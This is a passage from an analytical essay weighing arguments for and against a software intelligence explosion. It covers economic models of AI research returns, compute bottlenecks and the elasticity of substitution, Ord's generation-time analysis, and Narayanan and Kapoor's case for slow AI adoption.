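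Smith also describes an analysis by the economists Luis Garicano and Alex Imas, who accept that AI progress has accelerated but find that each further unit of progress has required more research spending than the last. They conclude that ideas in AI research are probably getting harder to find, which makes an explosion less likely. However, Greenblatt and Davidson also assume that ideas get harder to find. In the simple equation, this means only that β is above zero, and an explosion is still possible if λ is larger than β.

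Patel expects the opposite because of what happened in mathematics. Smith quotes him arguing that AI research, like mathematics, rewards persistence and the ability to connect ideas from neighboring fields, and that a computer can check many of the results. AI might then find many easy improvements that people have missed. This would help most at the beginning, so it is weaker evidence about r, which depends on how fast the ideas run out afterwards.

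### How long each trip around the loop takes

The equations so far treat progress as continuous, with every small gain immediately helping to produce the next. But a lab has to design, train and test a new system before benefiting from it. The philosopher Toby Ord calls the length of this cycle the "generation time", and shows in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026) that it changes what kind of growth is possible.

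In the worked case with r = 1.2, efficiency becomes infinite after 46 months, which mathematicians call a vertical asymptote or a singularity. Ord points out that if every cycle takes at least some minimum time, only a finite number of cycles can happen before any given date. Each cycle adds a finite amount, so efficiency is still finite on that date, however large the gains are.

A true singularity therefore requires cycles to shrink fast enough that infinitely many fit into a finite time. This happens if each cycle takes half as long as the one before. But if the cycles last 1 month, 1/2 a month, 1/3 of a month and so on, their total length grows without limit, so there is no singularity even though the cycles shrink toward zero.

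Ord takes an early example from the computer scientist Ray Solomonoff. Suppose computers double in speed every two years, and AI researchers running on those computers take over the work of improving them. The first doubling takes two years, the next takes one year, the one after that takes six months, and after four years the speed is infinite. The model reaches infinite speed only because it sets no minimum on the time a doubling takes.

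Ord thinks it very unlikely that real cycles could shrink indefinitely. An AI can redesign the ordinary code around a model in seconds, but gains from that alone would soon run out. Better pretraining takes months, and a successor to today's most advanced chipmaking technology could take decades. Ord considers it plausible that growth would speed up while AI shortened the cycles, become exponential at a much faster rate once the cycles could shrink no further, and finally level off.

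In the worked case, suppose that r is 1.2, that no cycle can take less than a month, and that each month-long cycle doubles efficiency. Progress accelerates for about 39 months, until software is some 8,000 times as efficient as at the start. Efficiency then doubles every month, about 7.6 times the normal pace, so progress never reaches the tenfold speed-up in Erdil's 2025 definition. To match Erdil's November 2026 description of ten years of progress in six months, each month-long cycle would have to multiply efficiency about sixfold.

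Skeptics can use this argument against the most extreme forecasts, but most proponents do not expect growth to become infinite. The argument also does not show that growth must slow down. Even with a fixed generation time, growth can be faster than exponential if each cycle brings a larger proportional gain than the last.

Ord's analysis also implies that estimates of r cannot settle whether growth ends in a singularity, because that depends on the whole future relation between capability and progress. A feedback loop with r below 1 today could strengthen later, and one with r above 1 could weaken. Ord would still count a measurement above 1 as some evidence for an explosion, but also wants labs to report how long their training cycles take.

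Deciding what A should measure is also difficult. The simple model describes an explosion in the amount of AI labor, not in intelligence. Ord notes that this may understate what is possible, because AI could also work on making itself smarter. But runaway growth in one measure need not spread to others. For example, a system's average time between mistakes could go to infinity just because it had become perfectly reliable at one set of tasks. Cunningham and colleagues similarly think progress is more likely to run away in "narrow" skills with answers a computer can check, such as programming and mathematics, than in the broader abilities most of the economy needs.

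Ord does not regard slower growth as safe. If AI made research ten times faster and the pace then stayed constant, each year would still bring a decade of progress.

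## How much does computing power limit AI research?

Nobody knows how much a fixed supply of chips would hold back AI research once AI did all the work. An attempt to measure this from four AI labs' spending gave opposite answers under two sets of assumptions.

In 2025, Erdil doubted a software-only singularity mainly because of the limits on experimental compute and real-world data. In November 2026, he told Patel that the main disagreement with Kokotajlo was still over how likely a software-only singularity was.

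### The two-input formula

Economists often describe output that depends on two inputs with a "constant elasticity of substitution" (CES) formula. For AI research, it is

Y = [αL^ρ + (1 − α)K^ρ]^(1/ρ), with σ = 1/(1 − ρ)

Y is the amount of research a lab gets done in a given time, L is research labor (human or AI) and K is experimental compute. The weight α, between 0 and 1, measures how important labor is at the starting point. The exponent ρ (rho) determines σ, the elasticity of substitution, and is negative when σ is below 1.

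Suppose L and K both start at 1, α is 0.5 and K never changes. At σ = 0.7, ρ is about −0.43. If labor grows a hundredfold, L^ρ falls to about 0.14. The average of 0.14 and 1 is 0.57, and raising that to the power 1/ρ gives 3.7, so research goes 3.7 times as fast. As labor grows without limit, L^ρ approaches zero and the speed of research approaches a ceiling of 0.5^(1/ρ) times the original, which is about 5 times.

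| σ | 10 times the labor | 100 times | 10,000 times | Unlimited labor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.8 times as fast | 2.0 | 2.0 | 2 |
| 0.7 | 2.4 | 3.7 | 4.8 | 5 |
| 0.8 | 2.7 | 5.3 | 11 | 16 |
| 0.9 | 2.9 | 7.5 | 32 | About 500 |
| 1 | 3.2 | 10 | 100 | No ceiling |

Moving σ from 0.7 to 0.9 raises the ceiling a hundredfold. Erdil's 2025 definition of an explosion requires progress ten times as fast as normal, which is possible in this model only if σ is above about 0.77. His November 2026 description, ten years of progress in six months, requires σ above about 0.81. Skeptics and proponents who disagree only slightly about σ can therefore reach very different conclusions.

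Today's evidence cannot settle the matter, because the rows barely differ in the first column. With ten times the labor, research goes 2.4 to 3.2 times as fast for every σ from 0.7 to 1, and Cotra guesses that AI has made Anthropic's researchers about ten times as productive.

### How much weight compute has

The ceiling also depends on α, and an equal split between labor and compute is a guess. In *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, Ho and Whitfill estimate the weights from OpenAI's 2024 budget, which included about $1 billion for research compute and $700 million for salaries. That puts compute's share at 59%. The figure rises to about 75% if they count only research staff, include those employees' equity and use a broader definition of research. They settle on roughly two-thirds.

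If labor's weight is only one-third, the ceiling drops from 5 to 2.6 at σ = 0.7 and from about 500 to 38 at σ = 0.9. But spending shares reflect the true weights only in competitive markets, and the market for AI chips is not very competitive.

A large weight on compute can prevent an explosion even when σ is exactly 1, because r is then multiplied by labor's weight, as in Greenblatt's calculation. Ho and Whitfill estimate r at about 1 from OpenAI's staff and compute since late 2022, so a one-third weight on labor cuts it to about 0.3. They conclude that this adjustment would bring all their estimates of r below 1. Davidson's estimate of about 4, which makes no allowance for compute, would fall to 1.3 and still permit an explosion.

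### A limit on speed is not a limit on progress

Erdil and Barnett wrote in their Epoch AI essay that a σ of 0.7 would make a software-only singularity fizzle out before efficiency improved tenfold. They did not show the calculation, but the formula can give a similar result.

With compute fixed, progress accelerates only while r × s is above 1, where s is the percentage by which research speeds up when labor rises by 1%. s starts at α, which is 0.5 in the example. If σ is 1, s stays at 0.5, and progress keeps accelerating as long as r is above 2. If σ is below 1, s shrinks as labor outgrows compute, and acceleration eventually stops.

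Suppose r is 4. At σ = 0.7, acceleration stops once labor has grown 13-fold. If each doubling of efficiency has the same effect as two doublings of labor, as Davidson assumed, efficiency will have improved less than fourfold by then, which agrees with Erdil and Barnett. Acceleration continues until labor has grown 81-fold at σ = 0.8 and about 20,000-fold at σ = 0.9.

Once research stops accelerating, each further doubling of efficiency takes longer because ideas get harder to find. Suppose efficiency normally triples each year, a lab reaches the fivefold ceiling immediately, and both λ and β in the previous section's equation are 1. Efficiency then rises 6.5-fold in the first year instead of the usual threefold. After two years, it is 12 times the starting level, compared with 9 times on the old trend. After three years, it is 17 times the starting level, but the old trend would have reached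 27 times because it includes a growing supply of chips and staff.

A lab in this position would lead for about two and a half years. A lead that long would matter to its competitors and to governments, but it is much less than an intelligence explosion. Real labs would also keep buying chips, which would raise the ceiling.

### Factories as a guide to AI research

Erdil and Barnett took the 0.7 from a 2014 study by the economists Oberfield and Raval, who estimated how easily labor and capital could replace each other in US manufacturing. Erdil and Barnett gave it as one example from the wider economy and said they knew of no good estimate for AI research.

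Tom Davidson replied in the 2025 essay *Will compute bottlenecks prevent a software intelligence explosion?* He had heard that economists' estimates of ρ range from −1.2 to −0.15. These values imply a σ between about 0.45 and 0.87 and a ceiling between 2 and 100 times normal speed. Davidson gave several reasons to expect a higher σ in AI research.

Economists usually estimate σ over a short period. A factory that suddenly doubles its staff has too few machines for them, but over several years it can reorganize. Charles Jones suggested in 2003 that short-run estimates of σ are low for this reason and that σ is 1 in the long run. Davidson thinks very fast AI workers might reorganize research in days or weeks. That is uncertain, because finding a better way to organize research may itself take trial and error, and trials need compute.

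The data also cover too narrow a range. In a typical study, the ratio of labor to capital varies only about twofold, whereas an explosion would raise research labor by many orders of magnitude. Nobody has tested the formula over such a range, which weakens the case for any particular σ, including Davidson's.

The manufacturing data also measure the effect of adding workers, not of making them smarter or faster. Davidson cites a survey by Eli Lifland and Kokotajlo, who asked eight AI researchers what would happen if everyone at a lab were as good as its best employee instead of its median one. The median answer was that AI progress would be six times as fast. This is hard to reconcile with a σ of 0.7, under which even unlimited labor makes research only five times as fast, though the two figures do not strictly conflict. The sixfold speedup is relative to a lab staffed entirely by median researchers,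 which would be slower than a real lab. The survey is also weak evidence because it rests on eight people's guesses.

Davidson also considers a ceiling below 10 implausible in itself, and one below 30 somewhat implausible. He has asked AI researchers what they could do with almost unlimited labor. They could, for example, improve every part of the software, design better experiments and stop unpromising ones early. A washing-machine factory has fewer such options. He therefore thinks ρ most likely lies between −0.2 and 0, which means σ is between 0.83 and 1. He acknowledges that a skeptic could accept a low ceiling.

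According to Davidson, the exact value of ρ within that range makes little difference until labor has grown about 100,000-fold, but the formula suggests that it matters earlier. With a thousand times the labor, research goes 32 times as fast if ρ is 0 but only 10 times as fast if ρ is −0.2. This difference determines whether Erdil's November 2026 description could come true.

Davidson put the chance of an explosion despite the compute bottleneck at 10–40%, an estimate he called very tentative. He defined an explosion as at least a 100,000-fold increase in effective training compute within a year without more hardware. If algorithmic efficiency normally triples each year, that is more than ten years of software progress. Davidson added that he did not know whether he disagreed with Epoch's writers about the overall conclusion. The lower end of his range matches Erdil's 10%, although Davidson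 set no deadline and Erdil was considering a milder speed-up.

### Has either input run short before?

One commenter on Davidson's essay estimated that the compute available for AI experiments had grown about 100-million-fold in the 13 years since AlexNet, an influential image-recognition network from 2012. The commenter estimated that labor at the leading edge of the field had grown perhaps 1,000- to 10,000-fold over the same period.

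If σ were as low as 0.7, such uneven growth should mean that either labor was nearly worthless in 2012 because there was too little compute, or compute is nearly worthless now because there is too little labor. In the second case, adding AI researchers should greatly speed up research before compute becomes the limit. The commenter also pointed out that a low σ implies labs should spend a falling share of their budgets on compute as chips get cheaper, but that share seemed to be rising.

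Davidson found this a compelling argument against the simple formula and became more confident that ρ is above −0.2. Labs seem to want both more labor and more compute, since they pay top researchers very high salaries and those researchers ask for more compute. Another commenter suggested that famous researchers are valuable partly because they attract investors, whose money buys more chips. High salaries would then be weaker evidence of how useful labor is.

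Erdil and Barnett drew a more cautious conclusion from the same growth. Of the software fields Epoch had studied, AI had the fastest growth in experimental compute and the fastest software progress, each about three- to fourfold a year. They took this as a sign that compute matters for software progress, but conceded that it does not show whether labor could replace compute. AI labs' growing budgets might also have caused both trends.

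They also argued from history that programming libraries and AI coding tools had already automated a lot of research work by March 2025, but science had not accelerated dramatically. METR's finding that Anthropic's progress has since doubled in speed weakens this argument, at least for AI research.

However, extra compute may have contributed to that doubling. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, argues that a lab whose researchers become more productive has a strong incentive to give them more compute for experiments. Allowing for this lowers AI's share of the acceleration from METR's 80% to less than 50%. METR had ruled out faster growth in training compute as the explanation, but experiments use separate compute.

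Tadepalli uses a model by Greenblatt in which software progress is proportional to labor^0.55 × compute^0.45. In that model, ten times the labor makes research 3.5 times as fast if compute stays the same, and ten times as fast if compute also grows tenfold. The recent speed-up at Anthropic may therefore be larger than AI could achieve without new chips.

### Opposite answers from the same four labs

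In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, Whitfill and Wu (2025) estimated σ from data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. They assumed that each lab chooses the cheapest combination of staff and compute for its research. Compute has become much cheaper relative to wages, so the labs' response shows how readily they replace staff with compute. If compute per employee rises by 2% each time wages rise by 1% relative to the price of compute, σ is 2.

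With 27 yearly observations, their basic model gave a σ of 2.58, which would make labor an easy substitute for compute. In the formula with equal weights, a hundredfold increase in labor would make research about 35 times as fast on the same chips, and adding more labor could speed it up without limit.

Their other model assumes that research needs experiments close in size to the lab's largest training run. As that run grows, each useful experiment requires more compute, and the price of such an experiment has risen faster than wages. This model gave a σ of −0.10. A negative σ is impossible in theory, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero, the value at which labor cannot replace experiments at all.

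| | Research needs compute of any kind | Research needs near-frontier experiments |
|---|---|---|
| Estimated σ | 2.58 | −0.10 |
| Standard error | 0.34 | 0.18 |
| Relation between the inputs | Labor easily replaces compute | Labor cannot replace experiments |
| Explosion on fixed chips | Possible if ideas do not get harder to find too quickly | Implausible |

Whitfill and Wu call an explosion implausible in the second case because it would require each discovery to make the next one easier, so that even a research team of fixed size would speed up. Software progress has instead required more and more effort so far.

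They see a reason to distrust the basic model. If it were correct, adding the size of the lab's training runs to it should not change the estimate of σ, but doing so lowers the estimate from 2.58 to about zero. However, the basic model has better data, and the other model's data have a serious weakness.

Labs rarely publish how much compute they use for research. A news report said that OpenAI's research compute cost a third as much as its training compute in 2024, and Whitfill and Wu applied that ratio to every lab and year. In effect, they assumed that the number of near-frontier experiments had never changed, although this number was one of the two inputs they wanted to study. The fixed ratio also means that training compute, which they add as a control in the second model, is three times their figure for research compute. That leaves the model to explain mostly how staff numbers changed.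 A σ near zero could reflect this assumption as much as how labs work.

The wage data are also partly guesswork, and the staff numbers include people who do no research. Labs may have bought more compute because investors gave them more money or because larger models worked better, rather than because compute had become cheaper. That would make labor look easier to replace than it is. Whitfill and Wu advise caution about their estimates, and neither is reliable enough to outweigh other evidence.

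### Do useful experiments need to be large?

The two models differ on whether software progress reduces the compute each experiment needs. If it does, as Eth and Davidson argue, doubling efficiency doubles both the number of experiments a lab can run and the number of its AI researchers. In the CES formula, doubling both inputs doubles output whatever σ is, so compute is no longer a bottleneck and progress again accelerates whenever r is above 1.

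Davidson considers this one of his strongest replies. But if useful experiments must be close in size to the lab's largest model, better algorithms do not let the lab run more of them. Suppose each experiment uses 1% of the compute of the largest training run. A better algorithm makes both the experiment and the largest run more powerful, but the experiment still uses 1% of that run's compute.

Davidson answered that the largest training runs had grown much faster than the world's supply of AI compute over the previous decade. The number of near-frontier experiments the world could run had therefore fallen each year, yet algorithmic progress had not slowed. A commenter replied that the number might not have fallen within individual labs. OpenAI could have gone from spending $1 million on a model to $100 million and still had as many experiments of a given size relative to that model, because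 its research budget grew too. Davidson thought labs had increased the size of their largest runs faster than their total compute, but was not confident.

Even if experiments can be smaller than 1% of the largest run, a lab cannot shrink them indefinitely. In *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?* (2025), Henry Josephson, a research manager at the University of Chicago's XLab, argues that the meaning of "small" has changed. An experiment on hundreds of H100s, a leading NVIDIA chip of the time, is small compared with the training of GPT-4 but enormous by the standards of a few years earlier. Josephson suggests that experiments of this size have let labs find good algorithms without constantly training at full scale. That would explain Davidson's observation without showing that much smaller experiments would be enough.

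### Algorithms that work only at scale

Some algorithms barely help small models but greatly improve large ones. Erdil thought most important software innovations were like this. If so, progress with a fixed supply of chips would be harder than the historical record suggests.

Josephson's team looked for such cases in the published histories of several families of language models, and tested some of the algorithms on a version of GPT-2 with 165 million parameters, about a tenth of the original's size. They measured how much more compute a model would need to do equally well without each algorithm. Together, three methods that help at any scale cut the compute the small model needed about 3.5-fold. The transformer, the network design behind modern language models, can cut compute needs 10- to 50-fold, but only at large scale. Josephson estimates that algorithms like this account for perhaps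 99% of the gains so far.

AI researchers with small experiment budgets might reject algorithms that are useful mainly in large models. Multi-query attention, which reduces the memory a model needs, is one example. Researchers introduced it in 2019 and tested it mainly on models too small to run short of memory, so its value became clear only later, when models had grown.

The 99% figure rests on very few cases, because nearly all the scale-dependent gains the team found came from the transformer and designs derived from it. The team relied on earlier literature for the large-scale figures and left out improvements made after a model's initial training, such as fine-tuning. Those improvements often involve smaller models, so compute may limit them less.

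A fixed stock of chips may also be large. Today's leading labs have far more compute than researchers had when they invented the transformer in 2017, and can use any algorithm that helps at today's scale. If their stock stopped growing, they would miss only the algorithms that need even larger training runs. DeepSeek, a Chinese lab with limited access to advanced chips, trained its V3 model with about 2.8 million chip-hours. Meta's Llama 3.1, with 405 billion parameters, took about 31 million hours on more powerful chips. DeepSeek needed less compute partly because it used better algorithms, although Josephson notes that the most effective of them work best at scale. The case suggests that clever researchers can greatly reduce the compute they need, though it doesn't show that they can do without it.

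Scale dependence also affects estimates of past progress. Gundlach and colleagues found faster gains for the largest models, as one would expect if many algorithms work better at scale. If so, part of what looks like software progress comes from building larger models and would disappear with a fixed number of chips.

Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, accepts that such algorithms make an explosion less likely, but guesses that the effect is small. He gives an invented example about "mixture of experts", a design in which only part of a network works on each piece of text. The design might cut the compute needed 1.1-fold in small training runs and fourfold in runs 100,000 times as large. Someone who tested it only on today's models would record a fourfold gain from software, although most of that gain depended on growth in compute.

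Davidson thinks AI companies probably measure algorithmic progress every few months. The size of training runs changes little in that time, so the measured gain should be close to what a lab with fixed compute would get. If he is right, the companies' internal figures for software progress are a fairly reliable guide to an explosion. Even so, AI researchers might be unable to find another advance as important as the transformer without building larger models.

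### Getting more from each experiment

A lab short of compute can try to choose its experiments better, as the best AI agent in TasteVal already did on small, well-defined problems. Such efficiency gains would make compute less limiting, but an explosion could continue only with further gains.

Forethought's *Could Advanced AI Accelerate the Pace of AI Progress?* (2025) asked five researchers at leading AI companies about a more extreme case, in which 30 digital copies replace each employee and each copy thinks 30 times as fast. This gives the lab 900 times as much research labor. The researchers thought compute for experiments would probably be a bottleneck. In the formula with equal weights, 900 times the labor makes research 4.5 times as fast at σ = 0.7, 16 times at σ = 0.9 and 30 times at σ = 1. The speed-up could therefore be very large even if the researchers are right about the bottleneck.

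Greenblatt's guess that researchers would be 2.5 times slower with a tenth of the compute is also evidence about σ. With equal weights, the formula implies they would be 4.2 times slower at σ = 0.7 and 3.2 times slower at σ = 1, so the guess suggests that compute matters less than either case assumes. But the guess isn't enough to determine σ, because σ = 1 with a smaller weight on compute would also fit it.

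These guesses may also understate how much compute limits research. A researcher who loses most of their compute can still use what colleagues and other labs discover with theirs. If everyone lost the same share, there would be fewer discoveries to use, and research would slow down more.

In a thought experiment from the discussion of Davidson's essay, a company has the same chips as OpenAI, but its researchers think ten times more slowly and its best researcher is only as good as OpenAI's median one. If this company would make progress about ten times more slowly, it would be a strange coincidence for the benefits of better researchers to stop at the level of today's staff. AI researchers who were ten times faster and all as good as the best human researchers might then make progress ten times faster.

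Davidson thought this was probably the strongest argument against the version of the formula based on near-frontier experiments. A defender of that version could reply that the slow researchers could not use all their chips, whereas OpenAI's researchers already want more than they have. If so, today's labs could be near the point where compute becomes the main limit. Davidson doubted this, because even slow researchers could use spare chips to search automatically through many network designs.

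AI may also find ways around the limit, for example by improving the ordinary code around a model or learning to predict the results of large experiments from small ones. Davidson argues that the compute bottleneck stops an explosion only if it blocks every such approach, because AI researchers can concentrate on any one that needs little compute. But that approach must also produce large enough gains, and Ord expects gains from the surrounding code alone to run out soon.

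### Experiments on the bottleneck

Ho and Whitfill think researchers have got most of what they can from theory and existing data. They propose several experiments:

- measure how much software progress comes from better data instead of better algorithms;
- give researchers randomly chosen compute budgets and compare how much they discover;
- test whether algorithms that work in small training runs also work in large ones.

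Patel commissioned a study that comes close to the first proposal. Patel and Jerry Han, a Princeton student, compared public training datasets and network designs from 2019 to 2026, using computing time worth somewhere between tens of thousands of dollars and about $100,000. Better data explained more of the progress in pretraining than better designs did.

Ho and Whitfill had written that such a result could make an explosion less likely, since AI researchers might not be able to produce good data by thinking alone, but they also noted that AI might improve data by checking and filtering it. Patel found that most of the improvement in the datasets had come from better filtering and better methods for generating synthetic data, which machine learning researchers can do without expertise in other fields. AI may be able to do the same, so the result does not clearly weaken the proponents' case.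 The result also covers only pretraining, and labs may have better data than they publish.

Josephson's tests cover a small part of the third proposal. The team showed that some algorithms help even a small model, but did not test the same algorithms at several scales. A complete test would include training runs as large as those of the leading labs, which very few organizations could afford.

Randomly assigning compute budgets to researchers would provide the most direct evidence about σ, but the budgets would have to differ a lot. With equal weights on compute and labor, cutting compute to a tenth makes research 4.2 times slower at σ = 0.7 and 3.4 times slower at σ = 0.9. Ordinary differences between researchers could easily hide that gap. Cutting compute to a thousandth makes research about 220 times slower at σ = 0.7 and 60 times slower at σ = 0.9, which should be easier to tell apart.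 However, a lab would have to leave some of its researchers with almost no chips for months, and σ might change once AI did the research.

AI companies could also publish data they already have. Davidson and his colleague James Tillman discuss the case for this in the Forethought podcast episode *Bottlenecks to an Intelligence Explosion in a Data Centre* (2026), since companies hold most of the information that would settle these questions. The most useful figures would include how much compute each lab uses for experiments and how much its new algorithms help at different scales.

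## Why do the "AI as Normal Technology" authors expect slow change?

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor expect slow change because a new AI capability has little effect until people have built products with it, learned to use them and reorganized their work. They think this will take decades even if AI models keep improving quickly. Their argument depends much less than Erdil's on the returns to research or the supply of chips. It is a good argument about the economy but a weaker one about a software intelligence explosion, because an AI lab can use a new model in its own research without waiting for others to adopt it.

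### Four stages at different speeds

In *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute in April 2025, Narayanan and Kapoor distinguish between inventing AI methods, turning the methods into products and getting people to use the products, and argue that each has its own timescale. In *What will be left for us to work on?* (2026), a keynote to machine learning researchers, Narayanan splits the third stage into early adoption and later adaptation, and illustrates all four stages with software engineering.

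| Stage | In software engineering | What slows it down |
|---|---|---|
| Methods | Models get better at writing code | Unsolved research problems; the need for feedback from real use |
| Products | Companies turn models into coding agents | The gap between doing well on a test and being useful at work |
| Early adoption | Programmers learn how to get dependable software from agents | People's learning curves |
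| Adaptation | Companies might write their own software instead of buying it | Organizations, professions and laws that have to change |

Adaptation is the slowest stage, and Narayanan thinks it has not really started even in software engineering. The analogy is to the electrification of factories. A steam-powered factory had one large engine that drove all its machines through gears and belts. Owners who just replaced the engine with an electric generator gained little. The gains came when they put power wherever they needed it and arranged the factory around an assembly line, which also required new labor laws and new ways of hiring and training workers. This process took 40 years.

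Safety slows things down earlier. As Kapoor and Narayanan argue in *AI as Normal Technology*, organizations let a system make important decisions only after it has proved reliable at less important ones. Average accuracy is a poor guide to reliability. An agent with 70% accuracy might get the same 70% of tasks right every time, and a company could safely give it those tasks. Or it might fail at random on three tasks in ten, and would then complete a five-task job only about 17% of the time. Narayanan's team tested models that three leading companies had released over about two years, and found that accuracy had risen sharply while reliability had risen by only five or ten percentage points.

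Developers also have to learn from real use. *Lab vs. Life*, a commentary on the framework, gives the example of Waymo's driverless cars, which crowded into a parking lot one night and honked at one another. Such problems are hard to foresee in a lab. AI also can't be trained on some of the knowledge it needs, because companies keep it as trade secrets.

### What "normal" means

Narayanan and Kapoor count electricity and the internet as normal technologies, and think AI could transform society as much as the Industrial Revolution did. Many readers took "normal" to mean mundane, but in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor (2025) explain that they only meant people should treat AI like other powerful general-purpose technologies. They add that "AI as Technology" would have been a better title if it had made the contrast with superintelligence clear.

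Narayanan and Kapoor also do not think AI's effects are predictable. AI companions and "AI psychosis" surprised most observers, while the AI manipulation of elections that many had predicted did not happen. They also cite a 2021 essay in which Kokotajlo tried to predict events through 2026. They call its predictions about the technology "eerily accurate" but say that those about society mostly pointed in the wrong direction, which Kokotajlo conceded. This supports their view that AI capabilities can advance as predicted without having the predicted social effects. It gives less reason to doubt a software intelligence explosion, because that is a prediction about the technology.

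They also do not expect capabilities to hit a wall. Interest in their essay surged after OpenAI's GPT-5 disappointed many people in 2025, but *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* calls this reaction strange, because a single weak model or breakthrough should not change anyone's view of the thesis. The relevant evidence is how people use AI. Almost a year after "thinking" models first appeared in ChatGPT, fewer than 1% of users used them on any given day. About 12% of US doctors asked a chatbot for a second opinion on a diagnosis in 2024, up from 11% the year before.

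Those figures are now old, but Goldman's finding that only a quarter of US workplaces used AI in late 2026 is also consistent with slow adoption. None of these figures measures how quickly AI labs adopt their own tools.

### Why they give no probabilities

In "AI as Normal Technology", published by the Knight First Amendment Institute in April 2025, Narayanan and Kapoor describe what they regard as the median outcome. They reject "fast takeoff" scenarios, in which AI becomes vastly more capable in a short time, but write that they "have not tried to quantify probabilities".

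They had given their reasons in 2024 in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, which is about the risk of human extinction. An insurer can estimate the risk of a car accident from past accidents involving similar drivers, but no past event resembles extinction by AI. Astronomers can estimate the risk from large asteroids because they have a physical model and thousands of small impacts to extrapolate from. AI has no comparable theory, so estimates rest on personal judgment and vary widely. In a 2022 forecasting tournament, the middle half of AI experts' estimates for extinction by 2100 ran from 0.25% to 12%, while the median superforecaster's estimate was 0.38%.

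A good track record on ordinary forecasts is little evidence of skill at predicting very rare events. Narayanan and Kapoor imagine two forecasters who both know the true probability of every event, but one never gives a figure below 1%. Showing reliably that the other is better would take around a hundred million forecasts under one common scoring rule and around a trillion under another.

*A case for nuanced risk assessment*, a reply by an employee of the forecasting site Metaculus, argues that probabilities help hold people accountable for their predictions and complement scenarios and other tools. Narayanan and Kapoor do not object to all forecasting, and they consider forecasts of AI milestones and economic effects more achievable if the forecaster defines the event clearly.

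A software intelligence explosion is harder to forecast than a milestone but easier than an unprecedented catastrophe. It has no close precedent, and modest changes to r or σ can reverse the theory's prediction. But Erdil's estimate of 10–20% over three years is not tiny, and people will be able to check by 2029 whether anything like an explosion happened, so the objection about rare events has little force here. The lack of good data is still a reason to treat any estimate with caution, including a very low one. Narayanan and Kapoor's "median outcome" is also a judgment about likelihood, and leaving out numbers makes it harder to score but no better founded.

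### What they say about self-improvement

The 2025 essay hardly mentions recursive self-improvement (RSI), which surprised Scott Alexander, who co-wrote *AI 2027*. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor reply that the obstacles to building and deploying powerful AI lie outside the AI system, so an AI cannot overcome them by improving its own design. They also consider AI researchers "nowhere close" to achieving RSI, and suspect that the field might be unusually bad at finding new paradigms. In a footnote, they concede that their whole thesis might be wrong, and that this is more likely if someone achieves RSI.

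By 2026, Narayanan was discussing RSI as something a company might announce within a year. In his keynote, he presents the framework as correct "unless and until" some discontinuity, such as RSI, makes AI's future effects unlike its past ones. He points out that a claim to have built AI that "built its own successor" could mean very different things. The AI might just have tried many small changes to a model's design or data and kept those that worked, as automated tools have done for years, or it might have replaced the ingenuity of the hundreds of thousands of people worldwide whose ideas go into AI.

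Narayanan thinks near-term RSI could greatly improve an AI system's speed and efficiency, because a computer can check such gains. He doubts it would do the same for creativity, which nobody knows how to measure well. This concedes quite a lot to the proponents, since efficiency drives the feedback loop in their simplest model. Greater efficiency would let a lab run more automated researchers, but the concession matters less if those researchers lack the creativity to find the next improvement.

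Narayanan also said that language models seemed far from having the "Eureka moments" in which scientists connect apparently unrelated fields. Claude's part in proving the Riemann hypothesis later that year suggests he was too pessimistic about mathematics. But the result fits his view that AI does best on tasks where computers can check the answer, as they can with a proof.

Narayanan thinks even successful RSI would not automatically lead to superintelligence. New medicines need clinical trials that often involve thousands of people and take 10 to 15 years. Chaos theory rules out a precise weather forecast a year ahead, however intelligent the forecaster. Narayanan and Kapoor think many other tasks have similar limits, and that people are already close to those limits. They predict, for example, that AI will not forecast elections meaningfully better than trained teams of people with simple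 tools.

These limits restrict what a very capable AI could achieve in the world, but not how fast a lab could improve its software. A lab could make its models a thousand times as efficient in a year and still have to wait a decade for the results of a clinical trial.

### From delegated tasks to an explosion

In September 2026, Narayanan responded in a Substack note to Anthropic's chart of how much AI had automated its research. He did not think the chart showed that an intelligence explosion or superintelligence was close, because it covered individual tasks, and several separate steps lie between delegating a task and an explosion. He used "recursive self-improvement" (RSI) to mean something narrower than AI helping to build better AI. Anthropic similarly defines it as an AI system that can design and develop its own successor fully autonomously.

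In an AI lab, the steps might look like this:

| Step | Example | What might still be missing |
|---|---|---|
| Task delegation | AI writes the code for an experiment, and a researcher checks it | AI that needs no checking |
| Task automation | AI does the coding without supervision | Someone to decide what to test and what the result means |
| Process automation | AI takes a project from idea to written result | Results that lead to better models |
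| Faster progress | Better models arrive sooner | AI that can do without people altogether |
| Recursive self-improvement | AI designs and trains its successor | Successors that arrive faster and faster |
| Intelligence explosion | Each improvement speeds up the next | |

Narayanan's main evidence comes from software engineering. In 2025, many people expected that once AI could write nearly all code, software output would explode, customers would build their own programs instead of buying them, and engineers would become obsolete. AI now writes nearly all the code at many companies. They release software somewhat faster, but Narayanan finds it unclear whether users are better off, and companies are still discovering problems with code quality, maintenance and burnout. He calls this precedent "no guarantee" but thinks a similar outcome should be the default expectation for AI research.

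Narayanan argues that writing and debugging code was only about a third of a software engineer's work. The rest was deciding what to build, and testing, delivering and maintaining it. If AI did the coding instantly and everything else took as long as before, the whole job would go only 1.5 times as fast. The non-coding work may even have grown as coding got easier.

METR's assessment of Anthropic, published about six weeks after the note, suggests that AI research has gained more than this. METR estimates that AI accounts for most of the doubling in Anthropic's pace. If that is right, the company has reached "faster progress" even though AI agents still failed at whole research projects in 2026 tests, including one by Narayanan's own team, so the steps need not come in order. METR's reliance on benchmarks is a reason for caution, as is Anthropic's plan at the time to sell shares to the public,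 which Salvaggio notes. A doubling is also far from the abrupt change Narayanan argued against.

He does not expect an abrupt change even if AI eventually does every task in most office jobs. He thinks AI can take over anything that people understand well enough to specify as a task. But people will keep the "interstitial" work between the tasks, which is essential but hard to specify, and their limited time will remain a bottleneck.

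This prediction is hard to refute, because whenever AI takes over a piece of work, one can say the work was specifiable all along. It also leaves out how much time the interstitial work takes. If that work made up only a hundredth of today's research effort, research could still become up to a hundred times as fast, more than enough to meet either of Erdil's definitions of an explosion.

### The production-progress paradox

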